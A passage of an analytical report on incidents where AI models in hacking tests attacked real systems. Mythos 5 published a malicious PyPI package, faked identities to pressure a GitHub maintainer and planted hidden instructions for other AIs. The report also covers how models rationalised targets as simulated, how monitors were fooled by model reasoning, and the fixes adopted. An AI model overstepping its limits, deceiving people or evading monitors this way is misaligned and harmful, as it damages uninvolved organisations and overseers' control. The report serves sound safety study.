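| What investigators added | Reruns that only read pages or data | Reruns that tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Total acting on the real company's system |
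|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, as expected if the model already believed it, but clues about permission had a large effect. With the notice in place, most of the remaining activity was browsing public pages and similar reading, and the more aggressive actions almost disappeared. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/48, so each condition probably had 48 reruns, and the 2.1% was probably a single rerun. The samples are small, but the drop from 69% to 23% is too large to be explained by chance.

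This is the most hopeful result in the Opus 4.7 case, because a sentence is easy to add to a prompt. It may also make the model look better behaved than it is. In all three runs it studied closely, Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task worked best when it was the last thing the model had read, and less well once the model had taken a few more turns. The original run lasted more than 2,000 actions, so a rule stated only at the start would have had to hold for far longer than any of these experiments tested.

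### The unreleased model that stopped

The unreleased model is a general-purpose research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. It began an ordinary exercise in which it attacked a machine through a gateway. The machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and the test environment shut it down while the model was still working. While searching for the machine, the model found that it could reach the internet.

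Unlike Opus 4.7, it paused to check whether what it had found was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens and running tests. The sites it reached had genuine security certificates, which pointed to the real internet, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

The model then scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Anthropic's July account. It concluded that the machines it found near its old target were part of the exercise and meant for other competitors, and it attacked them. It got into one company's application, which exposed credentials on a public page and had a flaw in how it handled database queries. There the model downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. In September Anthropic wrote that the model had penetrated several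 neighbouring systems, but corrected this the next day to say that it had tried several and got into one.

The model recognised the name of a real company more than 450 actions after it began attacking the neighbouring machines. It then declared the company out of scope and ended the attack without being prompted to stop.

In July Anthropic emphasised that only the newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real. The company wrote that the pattern was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it needed to test further.

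#### How often it stops

Further testing weakened the July interpretation. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in 5.5% of the reruns, and in none when investigators replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other identifying details look fake. The evidence that the company was real therefore had only a weak effect, and the model backed off in the original run by luck.

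The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions. The chance of stopping over a longer run depends on how closely the model's successive decisions are linked, which nobody has measured. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it was still attacking after *n* stretches would be 0.945 to the power *n*. Half of all runs would have stopped after about 120 actions, and 95% after about 530. The attack would nearly always end, but far too late to protect the company. If the decisions were instead closely linked, so that a model that reasons its way into continuing once would do so again, most runs might go on until the time or money ran out. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

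When investigators began the model's next thought for it with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening and never after a statement that everything was simulated. The model therefore acted consistently with its stated conclusion about whether the situation was real, and the problem was how it reached that conclusion.

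The model concluded that it was in a simulation by reading the evidence selectively. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from its deliberation to a separate copy of the same model, without the rest of the record. The copy judged 66% of the pieces to be signs of the real internet, while the model had labelled only 31% that way during the run. When investigators replayed the whole deliberation, the model decided that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was typical. Whenever they pointed out the selective reading, the model admitted some bias, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

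Investigators asked the model 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that this particular target was simulated or after narrowing what it would do.

#### A way out of the task

In one experiment that suggests a simple fix, Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that the environment had failed. The model did so within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where the target machine had gone down. When reruns started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, only 40% ended this way within ten turns.

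When the exercise broke, the model was entirely willing to give up. A few hundred words of instructions, or fewer, would probably have prevented this intrusion, but the chance of preventing it shrank once the model had put effort into an alternative. When investigators left out the option to exit and showed the model only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. In a long enough search, it could easily have mistaken another real machine for a simulated one.

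Anthropic also had other models continue the research model's run from the point where it had stopped. Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off about 14% of the time and Claude Opus 5 never did, though both are newer than the research model. These results do not support the idea that each new model is better at stopping than the last, but continuing another model's run is an artificial test. Both newer models did better than Opus 4.7 when investigators placed them at the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company.

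### Claude Opus 4.6 and a task it could not abandon

The January intrusion involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. While attempting a different challenge in the same Irregular environment, the model gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This broke the target and made the challenge impossible to solve.

The model recognised this and tried to abort with a command, which failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own testing software, not a fault of Irregular's. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it looked for permitted ways to reach its target, then explored its surroundings and found the open route to the internet.

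The model reached an outside party's machine and found a file listing a password, which it used to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token allowance.

Anthropic has published much less about why the model did this. It has read the transcript and asked follow-up questions, but has not done the resampling it did for the other cases. The model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its written thoughts and never asked whether it had permission. At one stage it wrote three times that some machines were probably not part of its challenge and could be "random cloud instances", but this did not change what it did.

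Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop. It also argued that the model was old and that its training had since changed a great deal. The attempts to abort are to the model's credit, and they fit the later experiment in which the research model left as soon as it had a way out. But each time the command failed, the model went back to work when it could have done nothing. A model that keeps attacking because it can't exit is dangerous, since exits will sometimes fail.

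Anthropic has not given the exact date of the intrusion, named the victim, or described what the model did with the additional credentials. Nobody can tell yet how typical the run was, or whether a clear rule about permission would have stopped the model as it stopped Opus 4.7.

METR is due to investigate this incident along with the others. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, METR also published a separate, less extensive review of part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the report itself.

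### What the victims knew

On July 27, four days after it began searching, Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations it then knew about. It reached two of them, neither of which had detected the activity. On July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. By September 9 it had notified everyone affected, including the victim of the January intrusion. For roughly eight months, Anthropic had not warned that organisation that its settings had been altered and that its credentials were in the record of a hacking test.

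Anthropic has not reported whether the third organisation or the January victim had noticed anything on their own. It has also withheld the names of all the victims, as *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) noted. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since naming a company with weak defences invites further attacks, but outsiders are left with only Anthropic's description of the damage. Hugging Face, by contrast, published its own timeline and corrected OpenAI's on an important point.

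Anthropic has not said whether the 433 users of the chat application, whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded, learned of the intrusion. Martin asked Anthropic and Irregular whether any victims were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch, but neither company answered.

### What Anthropic changed

In its August 31 post, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else was in place to stop Claude. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers.

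Anthropic's main addition is a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to environments with stronger isolation and began using unreleased models to search for weaknesses in that isolation. It paused some higher-risk training for several weeks to build a similar monitor for training.

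Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model itself. Testers must verify this before every evaluation and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They must also use live monitoring that can end a run.

Two of the other practices respond directly to these cases. One requires testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved, because agents that face an impossible task tend to look elsewhere. Checking beforehand might have caught some faults, such as a target with a 24-hour limit, but it would not have helped with the early Opus 4.6, which broke a working target partway through its run. A working way to abort would have helped, but the published list does not include one.

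Testers must also state which systems are in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies as a rule, while "You do not have internet access" is a false statement that the model may rely on. The resampling of Opus 4.7 supports this change well.

Anthropic's monitors had a more mixed record when the company ran several of them over the old transcripts. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, which is the least one would expect, since Anthropic built them after it had seen the incidents, as OpenAI did with its improved monitoring. Older tools did worse on the research model. The "auto mode" check in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.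 A monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged the research model only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. When given just the actions and their results, this monitor flagged nothing, so it would have missed a model that broke into the same company without remarking on it.

Anthropic has also added pre-release tests that recreate the conditions of the incidents. In one, Claude faces a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going out of bounds. Opus 4.6 took at least one severely harmful action in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a second test, the model cannot finish a coding task without probing or breaking out of its environment. The rates there were 56% for Opus 4.6, 48% for Opus 4.7, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading much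 into the exact rates, because an AI auditor adapts each scenario to provoke bad behaviour and a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. The newer models appear much less inclined to break out of a closed environment, but it is much less certain that they would leave a third party's server alone once they had reached it.

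## Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package

Of the four incidents, the one involving Claude Mythos 5 worries Anthropic most. The other models attacked particular machines they had found, whereas Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site and waited for someone to install it, so it could not control who the victims would be. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It went ahead after deciding that the internet it was using was simulated, and Anthropic spent much of its later investigation trying to establish whether the model really believed that.

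### How a package on PyPI reaches strangers

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Most packages for Python, a widely used programming language, come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public registry. Hakan notes in *Edition 14* (2026) that almost every Python programmer has used it. A programmer types a package's name into an install command, and the computer downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name. Anyone can open an account and publish a package under an unclaimed name.

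A package's author therefore doesn't need to know who will use it. A package can also run code during installation, before the programmer uses it. Earlier in 2026, attackers published doctored releases of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files from the victims' machines to a remote server, according to PyPI's report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026).

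Those attackers exploited names that programmers already trusted. A new name can attract victims too, because people sometimes try to install packages that don't exist. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) mentions a user whose AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, had recommended a nonexistent package. If an attacker registers such a name, anyone who then installs the package gets whatever the attacker put in it.

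A malicious package can also compromise machines without anyone choosing to install it. Security companies automatically install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware, and Mythos 5 compromised these scanners.

### What the model did

Mythos 5 had to break into an invented company's systems and retrieve a flag. About thirty actions in, it used credentials it had found in the exercise and reached the real internet, which a misconfiguration had left open. It then read a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. If the model registered the package name, the company's simulated staff would install whatever it had published.

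Anthropic doesn't know whether Irregular intended this as the solution, but considers it plausible. If the document was a deliberate clue, the exercise would presumably have needed its own stand-in for PyPI, and the model had some reason to expect one. But the model wrote that the testers surely didn't intend for it to publish the package on the real PyPI.

The model had settled on its plan by action 69. Carrying it out took more than 1,300 further actions, about 70% of the run. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, then tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one, but none of this worked. It also struggled with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* (Fadilpašić,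 2026) quotes it as writing "WHAT THE HELL IS WRONG WITH THE ANSWERS?" Eventually it found a free provider of disposable email addresses that PyPI had not blocked.

The model published three versions of the package. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies examining new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out after 1,881 actions.

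Anthropic stressed in July that Mythos 5 had not known the security company existed until the credentials arrived. Anyone who publishes malware for strangers to install cannot know who the victims will be, and the method is more dangerous because the attacker cannot limit the damage to a chosen target. It was partly luck that only scanners ran the package. Boyd, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web, identified it as "mlflow-ui", and Hakan confirmed this in September. The name resembles MLflow, a popular tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, so a programmer could easily have installed the package by mistake on a machine that was not isolated the way a scanner is.

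Accounts differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic credited PyPI's automatic security systems, while Hakan reported in the newspaper *Der Standard* that someone from Vienna stopped it. Both may be right, if the automatic removal followed a report from outside. PyPI was already blocking some email providers, and in October it improved its checks for disposable addresses (PyPI, *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again*, 2026). That should make it harder to get into the registry the way the model did.

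### How the model decided that the internet was fake

At action 81, the model encountered PyPI's bot protection and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". In its next thought, it considered whether it was in a simulation. It wrote that if PyPI was real, uploading the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and continued.

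Anthropic reported two reasons for that confidence. The model did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections. The systems it reached also showed the year as 2026, which the model took as proof that someone had staged them.

Both grounds are weak for the same reason. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, and people use the model months or years later. From the model's point of view, the real internet will usually show a date in the future, along with some unfamiliar certificates. An observation favours a simulation only to the extent that it is likelier in a simulation than on the real internet:

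P(observation | simulation) ÷ P(observation | real internet)

The real internet in 2026 is almost certain to show the year 2026, so the denominator of this fraction is close to 1 and the fraction cannot be much more than 1. The date should therefore have barely changed the model's belief. Unfamiliar certificates are slightly better evidence of a test, since some test networks substitute their own, but the model could have checked them. During its own run, Anthropic's unreleased research model compared a certificate authority's fingerprint with the publicly known one, and the two matched.

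Mythos 5 had better grounds than these for believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, and the network where it started was simulated, so it was reasonable to assume at first that everything else was too. But the model kept this assumption as evidence against it grew. When it found several real websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It speculated about simulated text-message services, and about whether a cryptocurrency payment page might have a button for faking payments. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

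This reasoning makes the belief impossible to refute, because every realistic detail counts as evidence of a better simulation. Unlike the research model, the model also never tested its assumption systematically. Anthropic called the model's assessment negligent as well as biased, since a capture-the-flag exercise is unlikely to involve hunting for cryptocurrency.

### Two readings of what it wrote

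Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, or it may have written this to justify what it was going to do anyway. In July Anthropic came close to the first explanation, writing that its models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones, although it also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, took the second explanation much more seriously than the company had in July.

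If the model was acting on a sincere belief that the internet wasn't real, better evidence that it was real should have changed both what the model wrote and what it did. If the belief was an excuse, that evidence should have changed the model's words more than its actions.

The two can also overlap, because people often sincerely believe something that suits them. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" covers this, and the company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

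### Fresh copies of the model judge the same evidence

As they had with the research model, investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies attributed 79% of the pieces to real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled only about 1% of incoming evidence as real (three instances). It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% was real.

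The gap is very large, and it rules out the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 couldn't recognise the real internet. It does not by itself show that the model was rationalising. The copies saw none of the earlier record, including the statement that there was no internet access, so they lacked the original's best reason for expecting a simulation. The investigators also asked the copies the question directly, while the original raised it only when it chose to. Even a perfectly honest model would show some of this gap if it had been given false information at the start. But it should also have changed its mind at some point during 1,800 actions, and Mythos 5 never did so for more than a moment.

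### Asking the model about harm

Investigators then paused the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The answers changed greatly over the run.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about action 70 | Peak of about 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
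| About action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to about action 870 | Between 5% and 25% |
| About actions 870 to 1690, including publication of the package | Near zero |
| After about action 1690 | About 40% at first, then about 30% |

Just after choosing to publish malware, Mythos 5 would usually admit, if asked, that the plan could affect the real world. This is hard to reconcile with a sincere mistake, and Anthropic took it as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful.

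The later decline fits either reading. A model making excuses would have had more to excuse as time went on. But the decline could also have happened without excuses. An essay in the newsletter Contraptions about the Hugging Face intrusion describes how, when actions based on a false story keep succeeding, the success can seem to confirm the story. Every web page that loaded for Mythos 5 behaved as a good simulation of that page would, so each one could have seemed to confirm that it was in a simulation.

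The table shows jumps at about actions 870 and 1690, when the record had grown too long for the model to work with and a summary replaced the older part, a process called compaction. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose sharply after the second, although the internet was real throughout. What the model said about reality evidently depended heavily on which parts of its history it could still see.

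#### Changing how the question is put

In one smaller test, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given right after a dangerous action and 17% of those given after other actions. Anthropic called this difference only weakly suggestive of rationalisation. In another, acknowledgement doubled to 27% when investigators described the answer as private. A sincere belief should not depend on the audience, so this result is modest evidence that the model was holding something back. But an invitation to write privately may itself prompt a model to think of something to confess, and even in private the model acknowledged no harm in nearly three quarters of its answers.

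#### Confronting the model

Whenever the model conceded that it might harm the real world, investigators followed up by asking why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%.

In one exchange, at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The investigator pointed out that it had also said it wouldn't take the step if the target was real. The model had received no new evidence about the target since its first answer, but it replied that the 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less.

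Anthropic concluded that at least one of the contradictory answers could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may have changed its mind between answers, but if it did so whenever its doubts became inconvenient, that would fit the view that its stated beliefs were excuses.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests the two readings most directly because it measures what the model does. Investigators chose two points in the run: action 58, when the model was only exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the preceding output, or inserted a new one, to point more clearly to a real system or a simulated one. One edit, for example, added genuine-looking or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

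The edits changed how often the model noted that the target might be real. At action 67, it did so in about 11% of unedited reruns, 88% of reruns with stronger signs of reality, and almost none of the reruns with signs of a simulation.

Varying the evidence did not significantly change what Claude Mythos 5 did. In reruns from action 58, it acted outside the test environment roughly 74% to 89% of the time across the three conditions. From action 67, it did so about 45% of the time in each condition. In one rerun, it wrote that it seemed to be looking at the real index, "or a very complete simulation", and was "proceeding regardless".

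This result is the strongest evidence against the explanation that the model was sincerely mistaken. If it attacked because it believed the internet was fake, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to attack. The result is also more reliable than a single percentage would be, because it compares edited and unedited reruns.

A defender of the mistake reading can reply that the investigators counted hedges too, so the model may have written "this might be real" while still thinking a real target very unlikely. At the end of these reruns, the investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Acknowledgement rose only from 10% to 17% with the added signs of reality, and fell to 3% with signs of a simulation. The margins of error were wide, and those for the 10% and 17% figures overlapped. The edits may therefore have led the model to write down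 a doubt without taking it seriously.

#### A statement it could not explain away

In another condition, the investigators added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The result shows that Mythos 5 was unwilling to attack a target once it was beyond dispute that the target was real. That fits a sincere mistake, because correcting the mistake corrected the behaviour. It fits the excuse reading about as well, since an excuse needs some ambiguity and this line left none. The two readings differ on what the model would do when the evidence was strong but not conclusive, and in that case it went ahead.

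#### The effect of momentum

Anthropic suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. To test this, investigators reran it from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read. When one turn of its own activity followed the message, it stopped 55% of the time, and the rate fell to 45% after two turns and 40% after three.

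The model's obedience to the reminder fits both readings, because a rule about scope applies inside a simulation too. Neither reading explains why the rule's effect fell by more than half within three turns, since nothing in those turns made the targets more likely to be simulated or the attack easier to justify. A tendency to continue what it was already doing would explain the decline, and could also have affected how the model interpreted new evidence. If so, the model's statements about the simulation may have mattered less to the outcome than they would under either reading.

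### Looking inside the model

All these methods rely on the model's words or actions. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph describing it. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%), although the model had written no such doubts. NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model explicitly mentioned a simulation. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA description referred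 to a real one.

The investigators also applied NLAs to answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. They found a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%. They counted a sign as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in three out of five repeated readings of the same answer. One description portrayed the model as "building a justification for continuing".

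Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. NLAs can make things up. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description of it as building a justification may only summarise the text. Anthropic also gave no comparison for the 19% figure like the one it gave for the template lens, so it is hard to tell how often the signal would appear by chance. These results point towards unspoken doubt, but they shouldn't persuade anyone who found the behavioural experiments unconvincing.

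### A habit from training

Anthropic searched its training records and found a possible source for the belief. Models learn many computer tasks on mock websites and applications, where they are correct to conclude that nothing is real. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. This supports the reading that the model was mistaken, because it offers an ordinary explanation for the error.

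In the same records, Mythos 5 sometimes used the belief as an excuse. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and wrote that this was acceptable because the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, it needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without clear authorisation could be financial misuse, then used the card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The environment was a sandbox, but the model had recognised the problem before using the sandbox to dismiss it, as it later did at actions 81 and 82.

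Anthropic could not show that training had taught Mythos 5 this behavior. Such episodes became rarer as training went on, whereas they would be expected to become more common if training had been rewarding them.

Together, the experiments fit a biased belief better than an honest error or a deliberate lie. The model could recognise the real internet, its stated confidence depended more on its circumstances than on the evidence, and stronger evidence changed what it said but not what it did. But it stopped when someone left it no room for doubt, and nobody has found it privately planning to deceive. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion, saying that the model's interpretation was not well justified and that there is "some reason to question whether it was entirely genuine".

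It is easier to show that Mythos 5 was reckless than to show what it believed. A model that sees a 5% chance that its target is real, and accepts that the attack would be wrong if so, has enough reason to check before publishing malware. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic advises a model that suspects a test "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5 did the opposite, even on the most generous account of what it believed. The model also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in UK government tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

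### What outsiders made of it

Anthropic released the transcript of the run so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can use it to check the quotations and the order of events, but few can repeat the resampling, because that requires running Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

Press coverage has mostly repeated Anthropic's findings, sometimes with more certainty than they support. In *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Paganini (2026) wrote that the model "genuinely believed the whole thing was make-believe", but the experiments put that in doubt. In *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, Gooding (2026) treated biased reasoning and recklessness as causes. These terms, which are Anthropic's, are closer to descriptions of what the model did, and Anthropic says it could not find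 a root cause for the biased reasoning.

### The monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic ran the transcript through its monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review its models' activity after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that the activity was permitted. When investigators removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

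With the unreleased research model, the same monitor had needed the written reasoning to notice any harm. A monitor can therefore miss an attack whether or not it is given the reasoning, but running it both with and without the reasoning would have caught these two attacks. Anthropic says it is working to make the monitor harder to persuade.

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it takes effect, did better and would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a few reruns that continued from a denied action, the model often tried a similar action to get around the block, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic saw only simple workarounds and expects that auto mode would generally have stopped the attack, but Anthropic did not run enough tests to measure how often the model would have evaded it.

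## Intrusions reported on and after the day of the meeting

White House staff met the AI companies on August 4. The same day, the UK government's testing institute, AISI, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had again targeted strangers during a test. This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. On August 5, Meta reported an intrusion by one of its models. Google confirmed three in September.

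### What happened in the UK institute's test

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with one it already used. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but they could reach the open internet to download tools. AISI had not told them to use the internet only for that purpose or to leave real people alone. It said such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

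In ten runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It picked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

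The agent also sent people messages and files in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run what was inside. It planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though it wrote that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. By that account, the most serious part of the case was a failed attack, which did less damage than the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the victims of Anthropic's models. But AISI also wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several instances and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer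 might have passed the malicious code on to everyone who used the project.

### How AISI noticed, and what it concluded

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff soon found the malicious proposal, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on July 25. It lasted up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

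AISI concluded that the agent did all this to finish its task, and that the test had contributed to the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in others the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

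AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, as well as checks that each task has a working solution.

### Why deliberate internet access matters

In the Irregular tests, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was offline. On August 31, Anthropic contrasted this with the AISI tests, in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI stressed that no agent had broken out of its test environment, so better isolation from AISI's own systems would not have helped.

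Deliberately giving a model internet access makes its conduct harder to excuse, but it also makes the boundary less clear, because the model has to work out what it may do online. AISI should have specified the acceptable uses. Even so, permission to download tools does not plausibly extend to inventing people to deceive a stranger.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", characters the testers had made up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that claim for AISI. The researchers compacted the record into a summary at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. The model's original summary had described real people as simulated. The researchers made the wording neutral and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that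 the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while an AI tool simulated every outside reply.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 reruns. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not all of these reruns ended in an actual attempt.

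These results are more worrying than those from the PyPI case, where Mythos 5 abandoned its original route after reading a line of output that said the host was live. Where the evidence appeared may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just read, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic had found that reminders lose their effect within a few turns. Agents on long tasks rely on such summaries, so AISI's result may better predict how they would treat a warning they received hours earlier.

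The researchers also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers. Mythos 5 often concluded that an AI agent must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. The model also argued that the project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme. As in the PyPI case, it sometimes took the year 2026 as a sign of fakery.

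Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete its task. They pointed out that every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and any argument for a false conclusion has to be flawed. Their better argument was that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model and called their evidence about the cause indirect.

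Anthropic published its own assessment of the transcripts on October 23. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That is harsher than its September verdict on the PyPI case, which found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The September verdict, however, concerned whether Mythos 5 was honest about its own beliefs, whereas in AISI's test the model lied to another person.

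### Other models in the same situation

Järviniemi and colleagues did the same reruns with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all frequently kept attacking in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did this. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

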